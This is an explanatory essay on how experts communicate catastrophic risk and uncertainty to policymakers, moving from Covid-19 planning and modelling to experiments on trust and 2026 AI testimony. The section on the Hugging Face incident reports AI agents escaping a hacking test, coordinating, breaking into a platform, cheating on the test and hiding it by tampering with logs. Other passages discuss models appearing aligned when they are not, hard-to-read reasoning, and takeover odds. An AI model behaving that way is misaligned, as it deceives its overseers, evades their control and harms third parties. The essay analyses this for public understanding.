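Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, matched neither column. The planners had based the right-hand column on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, so nobody prepared for a coronavirus that spread as easily as flu. The Inquiry called this a fundamental error, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The assessments also claimed repeatedly that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and isn't satisfied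 that it existed.

A label such as "worst case" can also lead readers to underestimate how bad things could get. The 2016 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, warned that pandemics "significantly more serious" than the scenario were possible. It also said that the figure of 750,000 deaths excluded the effect of any countermeasures, because that effect was too hard to predict.

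The worst case was therefore also a conditional projection of what would happen if nobody did anything. Planners largely forgot the condition and treated the deaths as inevitable. They prepared to cope with mass illness and gave little thought to the testing, tracing and isolation that might have prevented it. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed, because a country also needs a plan for when prevention fails.

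In *About this module*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the civil emergencies team before the pandemic, replied that the team didn't have the staff to do that for every threat. Staffing does limit planning, but one more scenario, a widespread outbreak of a new virus other than flu, would have covered the largest gap. A government that prepared for AI catastrophe by planning only for an engineered virus would have a similar gap if the disaster were an attack on the power grid.

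The Inquiry also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, because very unlikely events can still do great harm. Mark Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, said that in early 2020 the government had been too focused on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. This is good advice for deciding what to prepare for, but not for deciding when to act. A government can stockpile vaccine against a 2% risk without vaccinating 200 million people, and ignoring likelihood in the second decision leads back to Mathews's standard of acting on any risk "greater than zero".

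### The Imperial College projection

On 16 March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* gave these totals for an "unmitigated epidemic", in which governments imposed no controls and people did not change their behaviour even as deaths rose. The modellers called this scenario unlikely. In it, each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others, about 81% of the population would catch the virus, and roughly 0.9% of those infected would die.

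The projection of 510,000 deaths was not a worst case. It left out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals ran out of beds, and it would have been higher for a faster-spreading virus. It was also very unlikely to come true, because frightened people stay at home without being told to. The paper made this less clear by using the word "predict" for an outcome its authors did not expect.

*Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* also projected what would happen if governments acted. For a slightly faster-spreading virus, it projected 550,000 deaths with no action. If the government closed schools, isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept everyone else apart, the total fell to 12,000 when the measures began at 60 Covid-19 patients entering intensive care a week, and to 48,000 when they began at 400. These triggers were measurable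 signs for starting or stopping the policy, which the planners of 1976 had lacked.

Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. Two days later Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told a parliamentary committee that deaths would now probably stay below 20,000. This was far below the earlier figure of half a million mainly because it assumed a lockdown, while the earlier figure assumed that the country did nothing. Critics nonetheless said Ferguson had slashed his forecast, and Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response, also described the change as an adjustment. Because Britain did lock down, only the 20,000 estimate could be checked against actual deaths. It was too low, as deaths in British hospitals alone passed 20,000 within about a month.

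Politicians used the larger figures for the opposite purpose. President Trump repeatedly cited the 2.2 million as the number of deaths his decisions had avoided. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports an Imperial team's June estimate that lockdowns and other measures had saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May, including 470,000 in the UK. This estimate compares what happened with a hypothetical epidemic without those measures. If many people would have stayed at home anyway, it overstates how many lives the measures saved.

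People can't test a projection against what happened if its condition was never met, but they can check its inputs. The June study estimated that only 3.2% to 4% of people in the 11 countries had caught the virus by 4 May. If that is right, an epidemic that reached most of the population could have killed many times more people than had died by then, so a figure in the hundreds of thousands for Britain was not absurd. This check is only partly independent, because the estimate of infections also relied on Imperial's modelling.

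A witness who warns of an AI disaster "unless governments act" will face the same problem. If governments act and no disaster follows, opponents will call the warning false and supporters will call the law a success, and there will be no direct way to tell who is right.

### What reached ministers

Even well-made projections reach ministers through committees. In 2009 Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together outside experts in a crisis, relied heavily on modellers. The chief scientific adviser gave ministers SAGE's view, and England's chief medical officer then gave a public health view, which left the politicians to resolve differences between scientists. Hine wanted ministers to receive a "unified, rounded statement" instead.

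Unified advice saves time, but the advice Ford received in 1976 was unified, and that was part of the problem. British guidance at the time of Hine's review already offered a compromise in which advisers gave one collective view but could record dissent. If ministers know that two of twenty advisers expect something much worse, they can at least ask those two why.

In 2020 ministers often told the public that they were "following the science", which the BBC called a mantra of the early pandemic. The phrase implied that evidence alone could determine policy. Scientists could estimate how many lives a lockdown would save, but not how much schooling or income was worth giving up to save them. The phrase also left scientists to take the blame for politicians' choices.

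The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, described the result as "too little, too late". According to Dunton's (2025) summary in *Covid Inquiry*, all four of the UK's governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, and quicker action could have saved more than 20,000 lives. This was the reverse of 1976, when a weak warning grew stronger as it was passed up to decision-makers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly to draw on a wider range of people. Open recruitment could bring in missing knowledge, but it would not by itself make ministers act on a warning they had already heard.

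### False certainty and the case for speaking plainly

Officials also made flat statements that they later reversed. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks because they were "not effective" in preventing the general public from catching the virus. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings. On 28 March the World Health Organization posted as a "fact" that Covid-19 was "not airborne". It later accepted that people could catch the virus from the air in crowded or badly ventilated rooms.

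In both cases officials had treated a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Few good studies had tested masks in shops or on buses, so officials could accurately say that nobody had shown masks worked there, but not that masks didn't work. Adams also said that health workers needed the masks, and many listeners wondered why masks would protect a nurse but not them.

Scientists rightly change their advice when the evidence changes, but people who were given the earlier advice as certain can't easily tell an honest update from a cover-up. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in autumn 2023. Reversals in scientific advice may have contributed to this decline, as may school closures, vaccine mandates and party politics, but the surveys can't separate their effects.

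Reassurance can fail in the same way. Hancock claimed in 2020 that the government had put a "protective ring" around care homes. In its October 2026 report on social care, the Inquiry judged the claim unfounded and concluded that the sector had been an "afterthought" (Marsden, 2026, *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*). His claim was worse than the early advice on masks because the government could have known what it had done for care homes.

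Officials have a serious defence. If infections double every three and a half days, they increase 16-fold during a two-week wait for better evidence. An American official made a similar point about delay in 1976, imagining what the public would say if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. People also need to know what to do, and heavily qualified instructions may not change their behaviour. The UK government's response to the Inquiry's second report counts the lack of "clear, unequivocal" public health messages among the failures of 2020.

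This justifies firm instructions but not false reasons for them. Adams could have said, in about ten seconds, "Please don't buy medical masks, because hospitals are running short. We don't yet know how much they protect people in shops, and we'll change this advice if we learn that they help." This might have led more people to buy masks, as officials feared, and a later trial on vaccine announcements tested whether candour has this kind of drawback. But when the CDC changed its advice five weeks later, the change would have been consistent with what the Surgeon General had told the public.

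## How listeners respond to stated uncertainty

Experts often keep quiet about their doubts because they expect listeners to mistake doubt for incompetence. In tests on thousands of people, psychologists found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in the speaker almost not at all, while admitting doubt vaguely reduced it more. Unjustified certainty can also reduce trust once bad news arrives. But most participants were members of the public answering online questionnaires, and legislators may react differently.

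### Numerical ranges and vague doubt

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, one group read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report. The table combines results from all four experiments.

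| Compared with giving no uncertainty | Number seems uncertain | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range added | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague statement added | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

These effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the range would trust the number less about 54% of the time (50% would mean no difference). For the vague statement, the figure would be about 65%.

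Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since a caveat is meant to make people rely on a figure less. Trust in the source matters more for credibility, and giving a range barely changed it. The researchers suggest that a range is precise enough to stop people from taking the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

One of the experiments used migration figures, which are politically contested. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. The team also altered a live article on the BBC News website for 1,531 readers. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate of 3.9% did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Writing only "an estimated 3.9%" did not make readers see the figure as significantly more uncertain, so a witness who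 says "an estimated 10%" probably conveys no doubt.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for Covid-19 figures in a larger experiment with 10,519 people. Stating a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. If a committee of 20 reacted the same way, two to four members would think less of a witness who gave a range.

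These experiments mostly used measured facts with fairly narrow ranges, whereas a researcher's range for AI catastrophe might run from 1% to 30%. The closest comparison is a version in which unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000, a twelvefold range. Readers' trust in the number fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale when they saw only the range, but did not measurably fall when they also saw the best estimate of 116,000. This gives a witness who has a best guess a reason to state it along with a wide range.

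Listeners may also pay most attention to the top of a range. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites studies in which ranges made a risk seem greater than a single figure did, and in which people considered the upper limit the most reliable estimate. A committee that hears "1% to 30%" might therefore remember 30%.

### Admitting that some effects are unknowable

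Lauren Howe, a psychologist then at Stanford University, and colleagues showed 1,174 American adults a forecast that the sea would rise about 4 feet in the next century, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* (2019). Adding that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7 increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Giving only the worst case did not increase trust.

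Half of the participants then read one more sentence, which said that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This eliminated the gain in trust. The share with high trust ended up 4.9 points below that of people who had seen only the 4-foot estimate. The loss of the gain is more important than that gap, which could easily be chance with roughly 200 people in each of the six groups.

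This result is a problem for anyone describing deep uncertainty, because the statement that reduced trust was true. Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable limits and avoid overwhelming people with factors nobody can quantify. This may be harmless for a sea-level forecast, but a witness testifying about AI who followed the advice might give a range for known dangers and leave out those nobody has described, which could be the larger part of the risk. That omission would be dishonest even if it pleased the audience.

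Howe's experiment doesn't show that admitting an unknown always loses trust. The storm-surge sentence introduced a new threat as well as an unknown, with no information about what scientists were doing about either. A witness could instead say which part of the risk the range covers, what it leaves out, and what research might reduce the gap. That is more honest than omitting the unknown part, but the experiment did not test whether it would preserve trust.

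### When bad news follows

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an announcement turns out to be wrong. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that it was "60% effective" and would let the government lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might be lifted. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure closer to 40%.

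At first, both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, although the researchers had expected the uncertain announcement to put people off. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident announcement, leaving their trust 0.34 standard deviations below the other group's. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further.

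This is encouraging for officials who worry, as some did about masks, that candour will stop people from following advice, but it is only moderate evidence. The participants read about an imaginary vaccine, and they got the bad news minutes later, although the story said a week had passed. The two announcements also differed in several ways. The true figure was 20 points below the confident estimate but only 10 points below the bottom of the range, so the uncertain speaker was also less wrong.

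*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing, including about uncertainties and harms. However, people can be wrong about what changed their minds, and the survey included only those who were already hesitant.

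The choice between words and numbers also affects how listeners judge a speaker after an unlikely event happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about an erupting volcano. Depending on the version, a scientist described lava travelling 3.5 kilometres as "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both. The lava then travelled further than that. The scientist lost credibility in every version, but lost most after saying only "unlikely" and least after giving only the number.

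The word "unlikely" seems to make people expect that the event won't happen. In related studies that Jenkins and colleagues cite, participants saw a chart of how far past floods had reached and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance that no flood on the chart had reached, as though "unlikely" meant 0%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues had proposed putting a number beside the word to prevent misunderstanding, but the scientist still lost significantly more credibility with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. The loss was not significantly greater with "20% likelihood (unlikely)", so an AI developer who wants to use both should probably put the number first.

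A second experiment, with 243 people, found no difference between "20%" and "10–30%", and both did better than "unlikely". A third, with 246 people, found no difference in credibility or in how worried people were, whether the estimate was a single figure, a narrow range or a wide one.

In later experiments with a fictional stock adviser, the advantage of giving a number reversed when the unlikely event didn't happen, which is the usual outcome. When a stock didn't rise, an adviser who had called a rise "unlikely" gained more credibility than one who had given a low percentage. A company that calls a disaster "unlikely" may therefore gain credibility each year that passes without one, then lose more than it would have with a number if the disaster occurs. These experiments didn't test probabilities as low as 1% or 0.1%, where most of the argument about AI catastrophe takes place.

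### How officials respond

Intelligence agencies have long worried that a percentage would make a guess look scientific and encourage rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that there was a 65% chance. All the officials then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

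The percentages did not make officials more willing to act. Across three kinds of operation, they lowered support by 0.10 points among the 208 officials in the main group, indistinguishable from no effect. The other 199 officials read only the hostage case with middling odds. Their support for a rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52 when they saw numbers, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The main group reacted similarly to that version of the hostage case, so the effect may depend on the decision. Perhaps readers think of the other 35% when they see "a 65% chance" but not when they see "likely".

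In a second experiment, though, officials and members of the public made their own estimates on questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words, especially if they were poor at the task to begin with. This supports training the people who make estimates more than it supports withholding numbers from the people who read them. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

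Officials also have to notice how strong the evidence is. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw invented study results and then estimated again.

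Suppose an official expects a rise of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a new study finds a rise of 6. By the standard rule for combining evidence, the official should close a fraction *k* of the gap between the two figures:

*k* = (variance of the official's belief) ÷ (variance of the official's belief + variance of the study)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the study's standard deviation is 1, *k* is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the new estimate should be 5.2. If the standard deviation is 4, *k* is 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.2, and the new estimate should be 2.8. Someone who ignores the study's precision might move to 4 in both cases.

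Vivalt and Coville found that the people they surveyed paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a study is, and responded more to good news than to bad. As a result, they were overconfident, and the range in which they were 95% confident was 31% narrower than it should have been. The researchers' biases were not significantly smaller than the policymakers', but with only about 80 policymakers, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

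People gave more weight to a study's precision when they saw the number of participants instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Similarly, Nakajima (2021) found that American state and local education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. An AI company should therefore tell a committee how many people tested a model and for how long, because members may notice "20 testers for two weeks" but overlook a confidence interval. This only works for dangers that someone can test, so there is no sample size to report for the risk of losing control of a future system.

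Elected politicians are mostly missing from this research. The exception is *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), which worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other municipal officials were willing to pay out of their own pockets to learn the results of research, and they changed their beliefs after learning them. This suggests that politicians do listen to evidence, but it doesn't show how they react when a witness admits doubt. Legislators also differ from all these participants in ways that probably matter. They hear opposing witnesses, rely on staff to summarise what was said, and may want a quotation to support a side they have already taken.

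### Which AI warnings move people

Some critics of extinction warnings say that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Warnings about extinction could still displace other subjects in a legislature, however, because hearing time and drafting staff are limited.

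Campaigners also want to know which warnings make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs was the top theme overall, followed by children, and existential risk came last, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

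Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, suggest several reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. They did not test these explanations. Their survey measured only relative appeal, so a theme could come last even if it moved many people. They report that about 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The survey also took place almost a year before the online panic of September 2026 over researchers' odds of catastrophe.

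One proposal is to campaign on jobs and children to create public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. This is honest if the campaigners are worried about jobs and children, as many people are. But a witness who cares mainly about extinction and talks only about employment is hiding their reason for testifying. The resulting law might also fail to reduce the larger risks, since a retraining fund would not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

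### The case against hedging

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe soon argue that public warnings should be confident and unhedged. They say that politicians are used to blunt language and that a warning full of qualifications doesn't sound like an emergency. They accept that overconfidence might damage a speaker's reputation among technical experts, but they think the public and policymakers matter more now. They add that anyone who wants the caveats can find them in longer documents.

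The experiments partly support this. Vague hedging reduces trust, and Howe's storm-surge sentence suggests that admitting open-ended unknowns can too. The hostage case gives some support to the idea that precise odds make officials more inclined to wait. But in that case the alternative to waiting was a dangerous military operation. With AI, a cautious official might see releasing a powerful model as the dangerous choice and want to delay the release.

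The evidence suggests that non-experts also punish overconfidence. Members of the public lost more trust in the confident vaccine announcement, and they also rated the volcano scientist lower for saying "unlikely". Politicians and journalists remembered the 1976 swine flu programme as a fiasco for years. Leaving caveats to longer documents is also risky, because lawmakers may not read them. Few senators read the full Iraq estimate before they voted on the war.

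However, the penalty for overstatement depends on listeners discovering it. Overconfidence is therefore most likely to damage a witness's credibility when it concerns near-term claims that can be refuted, such as a prediction that AI will take most office jobs by a particular date or a company's assurance that a model is harmless. A claim that AI will probably cause extinction this century can't be refuted next year.

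Laws usually take several rounds of hearings, amendments and enforcement, and the same witnesses often come back. Their later reputation therefore matters even if the crucial decisions are only a year or two away, as some campaigners think. Those campaigners would have a serious argument for disregarding it if one hearing could settle the question. If they are wrong about the timing, they will also need legislators who still listen to them.

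Hedging and urgency are partly compatible, because a speaker can give firm advice while admitting that the forecast is uncertain, as could have been done with masks. The uncertain speaker in the vaccine experiment still called the vaccine "the best available option", and people were just as willing to take it. An AI witness could similarly say, "I would pass this bill now. My best guess is a 10% chance of catastrophe, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, and even the low end would justify these tests."

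## What AI experts and companies have told legislatures

When AI witnesses first warned American legislators of catastrophe, in 2023, they described how bad it could be but mostly didn't say how likely it was. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that May that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed it. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it, much as the members of an intelligence board in 1951 agreed on the phrase "a serious possibility"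 without agreeing on the odds.

Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified together in July. Amodei said there was a "substantial risk" that within two or three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. That was more useful to a legislator than the statement, because it specified a danger and a time frame. But "substantial" could mean 10% or 60%, so nobody could score the forecast when the three years ended in July 2026. Bengio told the senators that he had cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades, which at least showed them how much an expert's view had changed.

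In December Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked participants in a closed forum for their p(doom). By autumn 2026 several witnesses were publicly giving their own estimates.

### Personal probabilities

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling" with human lives. Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. About a week later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that the UK Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence. He testified first in New York, where the City Council was considering ten AI bills. On 5 October, all 51 members heard from Coxon, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project,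 a small research group. Kokotajlo had spoken to a US Senate subcommittee five days earlier.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Above 10% |
| Turner | An AI takeover | "Roughly one in three" |
| Coxon | Humanity loses control of AI, "on the current path" | "More likely than not" |
| Kokotajlo | Companies automate the whole of AI research by the end of 2028 | About 50% |

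The estimates of 10%, 33% and 50% are for different events, so they don't necessarily mean that the insiders disagree sharply. One person could believe there is a 55% chance of losing control, a 33% chance that AI systems then take over, and a 12% chance that everybody dies.

Coxon's full sentence, quoted in Gioino (2026), *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, was carefully worded. It began with a condition, marked the judgement as his own with "I think", and gave odds only for losing control. It then said that extinction "could" follow. A listener can easily merge the two claims and remember that an Anthropic researcher expects humanity to die out. In 1988, people similarly applied James Hansen's "99 percent" to neighbouring claims as well as the one he attached it to. A second sentence from Coxon giving separate odds for extinction would have made his two claims harder to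 merge.

The witnesses had better support for their accounts of what they had seen at work than for their probabilities. Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Turner described sending Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and said Google signed the deal before its policy staff had finished reviewing those pages. A council can investigate both claims by asking for records or calling other employees. There is no obvious way to calculate a probability of one in three, or of more than half, from either claim, but a member who finds a witness's first-hand account convincing may well trust that witness's probability more as a result.

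A personal probability is honest if the speaker believes it and says how little evidence supports it. Coxon partly met this standard by saying "I think". The credibility of such an estimate is harder to judge. No outcome in the next few years will show whether Turner's one in three was right, so listeners have to rely on whether they like the witness.

Kokotajlo's figure is different because it has a date. In the spoken statement he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed that AI companies had an "about 50% chance by end of 2028" of automating the research process itself. He called handing that research to AI systems "a recipe for disaster" but did not give a probability for the disaster.

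The date lets legislators plan. If Kokotajlo is right, a law that takes effect in 2029 has an even chance of arriving after the change it was meant to govern. But legislators will learn almost nothing about his forecasting skill from the outcome, because the Brier score penalizes a 50% forecast by 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If he had also given, say, a 15% chance by the end of 2027, the penalty for that forecast would be about 0.02 if research was still not automated by then and 0.72 if it was. A witness who gives two or three dated probabilities therefore risks a worse score than one who only says "fifty-fifty".

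At the same Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, said that leading laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. "Could" is compatible with a 5% chance, so his statement will not have been wrong if this hasn't happened by autumn 2028, even though it sounds close to Kokotajlo's forecast.

Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that a former OpenAI researcher told British MPs about an Anthropic employee who considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. A committee can do very little with a second-hand figure like this because it can't ask the employee what "plotting" means, what period the 5% covers, or whether it was a forecast or a level of risk that seemed worth taking.

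### The Hugging Face incident

The Senate hearing on 30 September was about an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Some of the agents reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated the incident, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

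Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort, in which the agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks. Kokotajlo told the New York council that these agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether they followed human intentions, and that OpenAI took days to notice what they were doing.

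Seven per cent of the agents joined the attack, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how many agents will misbehave in future. The agents had been set a hacking test and were talking to each other. Seven hundred agents acting on each other's messages are closer to one observation of a group than to 700 separate observations. The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate against their instructions and conceal it, which some people had doubted. It does not establish how likely they are to do so elsewhere, still less how likely people are to fail to stop them.

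Painter's testimony was strong because he kept to what METR had found. Kokotajlo explained its limits. He said that there were several such swarms, that at least one seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, and that the company let METR investigate only one of the incidents, with six days on the premises. Legislators need both accounts because they could otherwise mistake an accurate account of one incident for an account of all of them. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, shared this concern and said that many incidents may never become public.

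Hobbhahn went further than the facts when he called recent incidents "our warning shots" and added that "next time, we may not be so lucky". Calling them warning shots assumes that something worse is coming, which may be right, but it is a forecast and he gave no odds. His most striking answer had a similar weakness. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." He then explained that researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and not fully understandable. It is a serious finding that this change had begun a year earlier. But someone who heard only "Minus 12 months" would think that people could no longer follow any of what the model wrote, when they could still follow part of it.

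The most restrained witness was Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers. He told senators that when someone attacked a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", but not necessarily inventing new attacks on industrial systems.

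Lawmakers responded more practically to observed facts than to personal probability estimates. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. In August a piece on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026), had pointed out that the same acts would be a felony if a human committed them. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September with questions that a minister can answer and whose answers other members can check. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asked what reporting rules covered such incidents and how confident the government was in companies' testing before release.

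The senators did not dispute Painter's figures, but they disagreed about what to do. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both feared that slowing down would let China get ahead. Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts its own internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. The argument had moved to Chinese policy, on which experts in AI testing have no special authority.

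### Analogies and hypotheticals

Kokotajlo told both the Senate and the council that AI safety is more like psychology than engineering, because companies train or grow their systems instead of designing them. He argued that this makes the industry unusually likely to think it has solved a problem when it has only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". The image briefly explains how a company could sincerely believe it had fixed a problem and be wrong. The phrase reached the headlines, and Fortune kept the important hedge by writing that fixes "may be" duct tape. If he had given a probability instead, the headlines would probably have dropped its qualification.

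But an analogy doesn't show how severe a risk is. Duct tape can fall off a garden hose or an aircraft wing, and the comparison gives a legislator no way to know which of these AI resembles. An analogy can also imply a severity that nobody has argued for. Kokotajlo compared METR's restricted access to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death, but forbidden to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. The comparison fits the restriction well, but it also makes the audience picture people being eaten, when the witnesses had described a computer break-in. He avoided misleading anyone about the main point by also giving the facts, one incident and six days, which a senator could use without the analogy.

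Witnesses can also avoid giving a number by asking legislators what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Jim Mitre of RAND opened his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), by asking what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of humans. The question is honest as long as the witness presents it as hypothetical, and it is hard to discredit later because Mitre made no prediction. But as with other planning scenarios, unless the witness says how plausible it is, members can't tell how much time or money to devote to it.

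Some phrases that sound like measurements are partly value judgments. Kokotajlo told the Commons business committee on 13 October that the industry's risk tolerance was "catastrophically high". His phrase combines an estimate of the danger with a view about how much danger a company may impose on others. Experts can help with the estimate, but the limit is for MPs to decide, and they could have asked him to separate the two.

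### Appeals to authority

The 2023 statement was persuasive because of who signed it. The signatures are real evidence that worry about extinction from AI is not confined to cranks, but they are weak evidence of how likely extinction is, as are the surveys of researchers.

Kokotajlo's use of authority in the Senate was more informative. He quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher who works on making OpenAI's models more capable, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam was describing his own work, and the admission did not reflect well on his employer. Kokotajlo also quoted Selsam's prediction that models will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", meaning they will appear to follow human intentions when they don't. Selsam has expertise here but was not reporting something he had observed, so the second quotation deserves less weight than the first, though a listener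 could easily weigh them equally.

The International AI Safety Report offers legislators a view of the whole field and is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. It gives no overall probability of catastrophe. The first edition, published in January 2025, said that some experts thought a loss of human control over AI was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. The second edition, published in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

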